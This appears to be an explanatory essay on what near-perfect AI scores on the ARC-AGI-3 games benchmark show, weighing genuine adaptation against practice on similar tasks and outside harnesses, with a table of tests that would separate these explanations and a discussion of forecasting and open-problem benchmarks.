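| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September, gives two scores on the games for Astra, the largest version of GPT-6. The foundation tested it with two harnesses, which are programs that pass the game to the model and its moves back. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. It scored 99.9 per cent with the other harness, Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's hidden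 reasoning from one move to the next and condenses it when it gets too long.

The runs cost $26,098 and $18,817, or about $475 and $342 for each of the 55 games in the test set. People received about $13 a game, plus $5 for each game they finished. On the second harness, Astra at its highest reasoning setting took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average.

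Astra had the same weights in both tests, and therefore the same stored answers, if any, so the difference in scores must come from how well it kept track of the game in front of it. Even with its reasoning setting turned off, it scored 96.7 per cent on the second harness, against 35.2 per cent on the standard one. If Astra had been playing back stored solutions, as the Brute does in Atari games, it would have had little use for a memory of the current game. But a system also needs memory to find out which of its stored methods applies, as with the agent whose controls were sometimes swapped.

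Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that the second harness is proprietary and rival developers can't use it. This is a good reason not to compare the 99.9 per cent score with another model's score on the standard harness, but a weaker reason to dismiss the result, because ARC Prize's description of the harness includes nothing specific to the games. The November scores of 97 to 100 per cent probably come from similar harnesses, since they include 99.95 per cent for GPT-6.

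In February, Chollet predicted that ARC-AGI-3 would last "about one year", or less if the large companies targeted it directly, according to a post quoted in a Hacker News discussion between intenex and other users. After Astra's result, he said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and moved his forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to an earlier date, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). He defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. His foundation doesn't claim that Astra is such a system, because the ARC-AGI-3 games are small and deterministic and have fixed goals.

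### Three explanations of a high score

The simplest explanation is that the models adapt to new tasks. Astra's notes support this. While playing, it invented a compact notation for the game, recording the positions of objects, the effects of the controls and the order of its next moves. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, accepted this as a genuine advance, although he has long criticised language models. He thinks it is still unclear how robust the ability is, and expects problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

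Another possibility is that the system has practised on so many tasks from the same family that it hardly needs to adapt to a new one. The ARC-AGI-3 paper describes how a developer could do this with the grid puzzles. A model writes new puzzles and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating the cycle can produce millions of puzzles. The foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, on purpose or not.

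Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses, although the test prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC. The model had evidently seen ARC material in training. But anyone can download the public puzzles, so knowing the colours doesn't show that the model practised on millions of synthetic ones, let alone that its answers depended on them.

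How much such practice can cover depends on how many operations each rule combines. If each rule is a chain of three operations chosen from 100, there are a million possible rules, and five million random practice puzzles would include 99.3 per cent of them. With chains of five, there are ten billion rules, and the same amount of practice would include only about 0.05 per cent. A model that solves the longer chains equally well must be combining the operations itself, even if it has met each operation before.

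The latest results also show that scores on the grid puzzles are a poor guide to scores on the games. Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, scored 96.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had almost the same scores on the puzzles, 96.5 and 83.9 per cent, but scored 72.44 per cent on the games. Heavy practice on grid puzzles, trouble with long interactions or a difference in harness could explain the gap between Inkling's puzzle and game scores.

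The third explanation is that the adaptation comes from something other than the trained model. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles using a program with no neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce the examples and takes about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. The company Poetiq built its search around a language model. Its software has the model write code for a puzzle, runs the code, corrects the errors and combines several attempts, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*.

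Outside software can also contain human solutions. The foundation released a harness that scores 100 per cent on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games by replaying recordings of human players. A harness from Duke University, whose designers had seen some of the public games, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a July 2026 entry called Tycho with a reported score of 100 per cent on the public games, at a cost of $2,986. These scores are weak evidence of performance on the private games, which are harder and use different mechanisms. According to ARC Prize, one entrant in the 2026 competition found that results on the public games predicted the official score poorly.

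Some of the software around a model can be the model's own work, though. In a separate test, Astra could run code and wrote tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find paths, then added one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols. Astra wrote these after it encountered the game, so they are a product of adaptation, whereas the Duke designers worked out part of their strategy beforehand.

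### Training on the test puzzle itself

Fine-tuning at test time is the hardest case to classify, because it changes the model's weights during the test. In 2024 Jack Cole's model, with 240 million parameters, scored 35 per cent on ARC with this fine-tuning and 1 or 2 per cent without it. The method never uses the answer to the test question.

1. The developer starts with a model that has already trained on many generated puzzles, and makes a temporary copy of it.
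2. A program hides the output of one example and turns it into a practice question, with the other example as the only clue. Two examples give two practice questions.
3. The program rotates and reflects the grids, which gives eight orientations of each question, and swaps the colours around. With ten colour schemes, the two questions become 160. In a rotated version the cells fall sideways, but they do so in both the clue and the answer, so the question still makes sense.
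4. The copy trains on these questions for a short time.
5. The copy then receives both examples and the real test input, and predicts the output. It can also answer several rotated versions, turn the answers back and take the most common one.
6. The program deletes the copy, and the next puzzle starts from the original weights.

The meta-learner MAML adapts in much the same way, using a few steps of training to adjust its weights to each new task before it answers. In the 2024 competition, a system that adjusted its weights to new puzzles scored 53.5 per cent on the private ARC-AGI-1 set. The winners of the 2025 competition combined this method with synthetic practice puzzles and scored 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, at 20 cents a puzzle.

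Cole's system also needed practice on millions of generated puzzles. If it fails without that practice and scores 1 or 2 per cent without adaptation, no particular share of the 35 per cent can be attributed to memory.

CompressARC, a prize-winning entry from 2025, uses a network that starts untrained and trains only on the puzzle it has to solve, so it can't have stored any earlier puzzle. It searches for the shortest description of the puzzle's grids. ARC Prize gives its score as roughly 20 to 34 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Its designer chose a network structure that favours some rules over others, but a fifth or more of ARC-AGI-1 can evidently be solved without stored answers.

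### Evidence that would separate the explanations

A final score is consistent with all three explanations, and usually more than one is partly true. They imply different results when a tester removes one ingredient.

| Change to the test | The model adapts | Practice covers the family | Outside software adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model without similar tasks | Small loss | Large loss | Small loss |
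| Use rules that none of the practice tasks contained | Small loss | Large loss | Depends on the software |
| Remove the search, fine-tuning or harness | Small loss | Small loss | Large loss |

The last change is the easiest for outsiders to make, but the result still needs interpreting, as Astra's two scores show. A harness that only preserves memory is like a notebook, and any player does worse without it. Only the developer can make the first change, which would be very expensive for a large model.

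The number of actions a system spends exploring would be informative too. Suppose a new game can have *k* different control schemes, all equally likely, and each key press has *b* distinguishable outcomes. To find out which scheme it has, a player needs at least

$$\frac{\log k}{\log b}$$

presses in the worst case. With 16 schemes and two outcomes, that is four. A system that heads straight for the goal in game after game, without any test presses, must have known something about the controls already. Astra's advantage over people could come from better inference or from greater familiarity with games of this kind. A comparison with the minimum number of test presses could help to decide between them, but the tester would have to choose the control scheme at random so that familiarity is no help.

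### Questions nobody can answer yet

A private test set can leak, so an alternative is to ask questions whose answers don't exist yet. In ForecastBench, a benchmark that keeps adding new questions, and in tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus, participants give probabilities for future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

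The outcome can't be in the training data, but its usual frequency can. Suppose that things stay as they are in 90 per cent of cases, for example when the question is whether a central bank will change its interest rate this month. A table that always gives a 10 per cent chance of change has an average Brier score of

$$0.9 \times 0.1^2 + 0.1 \times 0.9^2 = 0.09$$

compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50 per cent. Stored frequencies have taken care of most of the avoidable error, as they will whenever the future resembles the past. Only the improvement on 0.09 is evidence of anything more, and it takes many questions to measure. With 100 questions, chance alone gives the table's average a standard deviation of 0.024, so a forecaster who scores 0.07 may just have been lucky. A system with access to the internet can also copy the odds from a betting market, in which case it takes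 its forecast from other people.

Tests on past events avoid the long wait for outcomes, but the answer can leak in again if a search turns up an article from after the event.

Testing a system on unsolved mathematics problems avoids both leaked solutions and lucky guesses, because no solution can be in the training data and a proof is either valid or not. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős, announced in September 2026, is a benchmark of such problems. It is named after the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who left behind hundreds of open problems. Because the list is fixed, readers can also see how many problems a system failed to solve, which they can't learn from an announcement of a single success.

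Some problems count as open only because nobody has noticed that an old paper settles them. Few people have tried to solve others. Someone might disprove a conjecture by having a computer check larger and larger numbers until one breaks the pattern. The counterexample would be new, but the method is decades old and in textbooks. Solving a problem on which every known method has failed for years would be much better evidence of a new procedure. Someone who knows the field has to read the proof and decide which kind of problem it solved.

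Success in mathematics also may not extend to other fields. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, found it odd that models good enough to refute an Erdős conjecture did so badly on ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-5.6 had just scored 7.8 per cent. The ARC-AGI-3 paper's explanation is that reasoning models do well where their training covers the subject and a program can check the answers. Mathematics meets both conditions, but a game with unknown rules met neither until developers could build practice games. The later scores do not show whether developers built them.

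### Novelty depends on the training data

The same puzzle can be new to one system and routine for another, so novelty belongs to a task and a system's experience together. One way to express it is

$$\text{novelty} = \frac{H(\text{method} \mid \text{training data})}{H(\text{method})}$$

where *H* is again the length of the shortest program, so the ratio is the share of the method that the training data leave to be worked out. Suppose a solution takes 2,000 bits to write down. If the training data contain a similar method, 100 bits may be enough to identify it and adapt it, and the novelty is 5 per cent. For a system that has seen nothing of the kind, it is close to 100 per cent. Both systems can give the same correct answer and get the same score.

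No program can compute *H* exactly, and companies rarely let outsiders see the training data. Even with full access, a search for matching text would find copies of a question but could easily miss the same method described in other words.

ARC-AGI-3 used a practical version of this idea. Its designers tried to write one program that solved two games, and rejected the pair as too similar if that program was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate programs combined. This is a lenient standard. If two games each need 400 lines and share 300 of them, a joint program has 500 lines, which is only 37.5 per cent shorter than 800. The pair passes, although three quarters of each solution is the same. The test also compares the games with one another, but a model's score depends on how similar they are to its training. The designers tried to avoid resemblances to existing video games, but they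 couldn't check for resemblances to practice games that a company had generated for itself.

Companies had time to generate such games. The foundation showed an early version of ARC-AGI-3 in the summer of 2025, more than a year before Astra's result, and anyone can see the format in the 25 public games. ARC Prize doesn't report what Astra was trained on. Chollet's statements leave both possibilities open. When the benchmark came out, he said that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. A month earlier, he had written that scores would rise fast if companies targeted the test.

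Outsiders can sometimes prove that a task is familiar, as when Gemini named the colours, but a model that shows no such sign may have trained on similar tasks just as much. An auditor with access to the training data could at least look for such tasks and count them. Without an auditor, testers can write new tasks after a company finishes training a model and use each only once, because a company that runs the model on its own computers also receives the questions.
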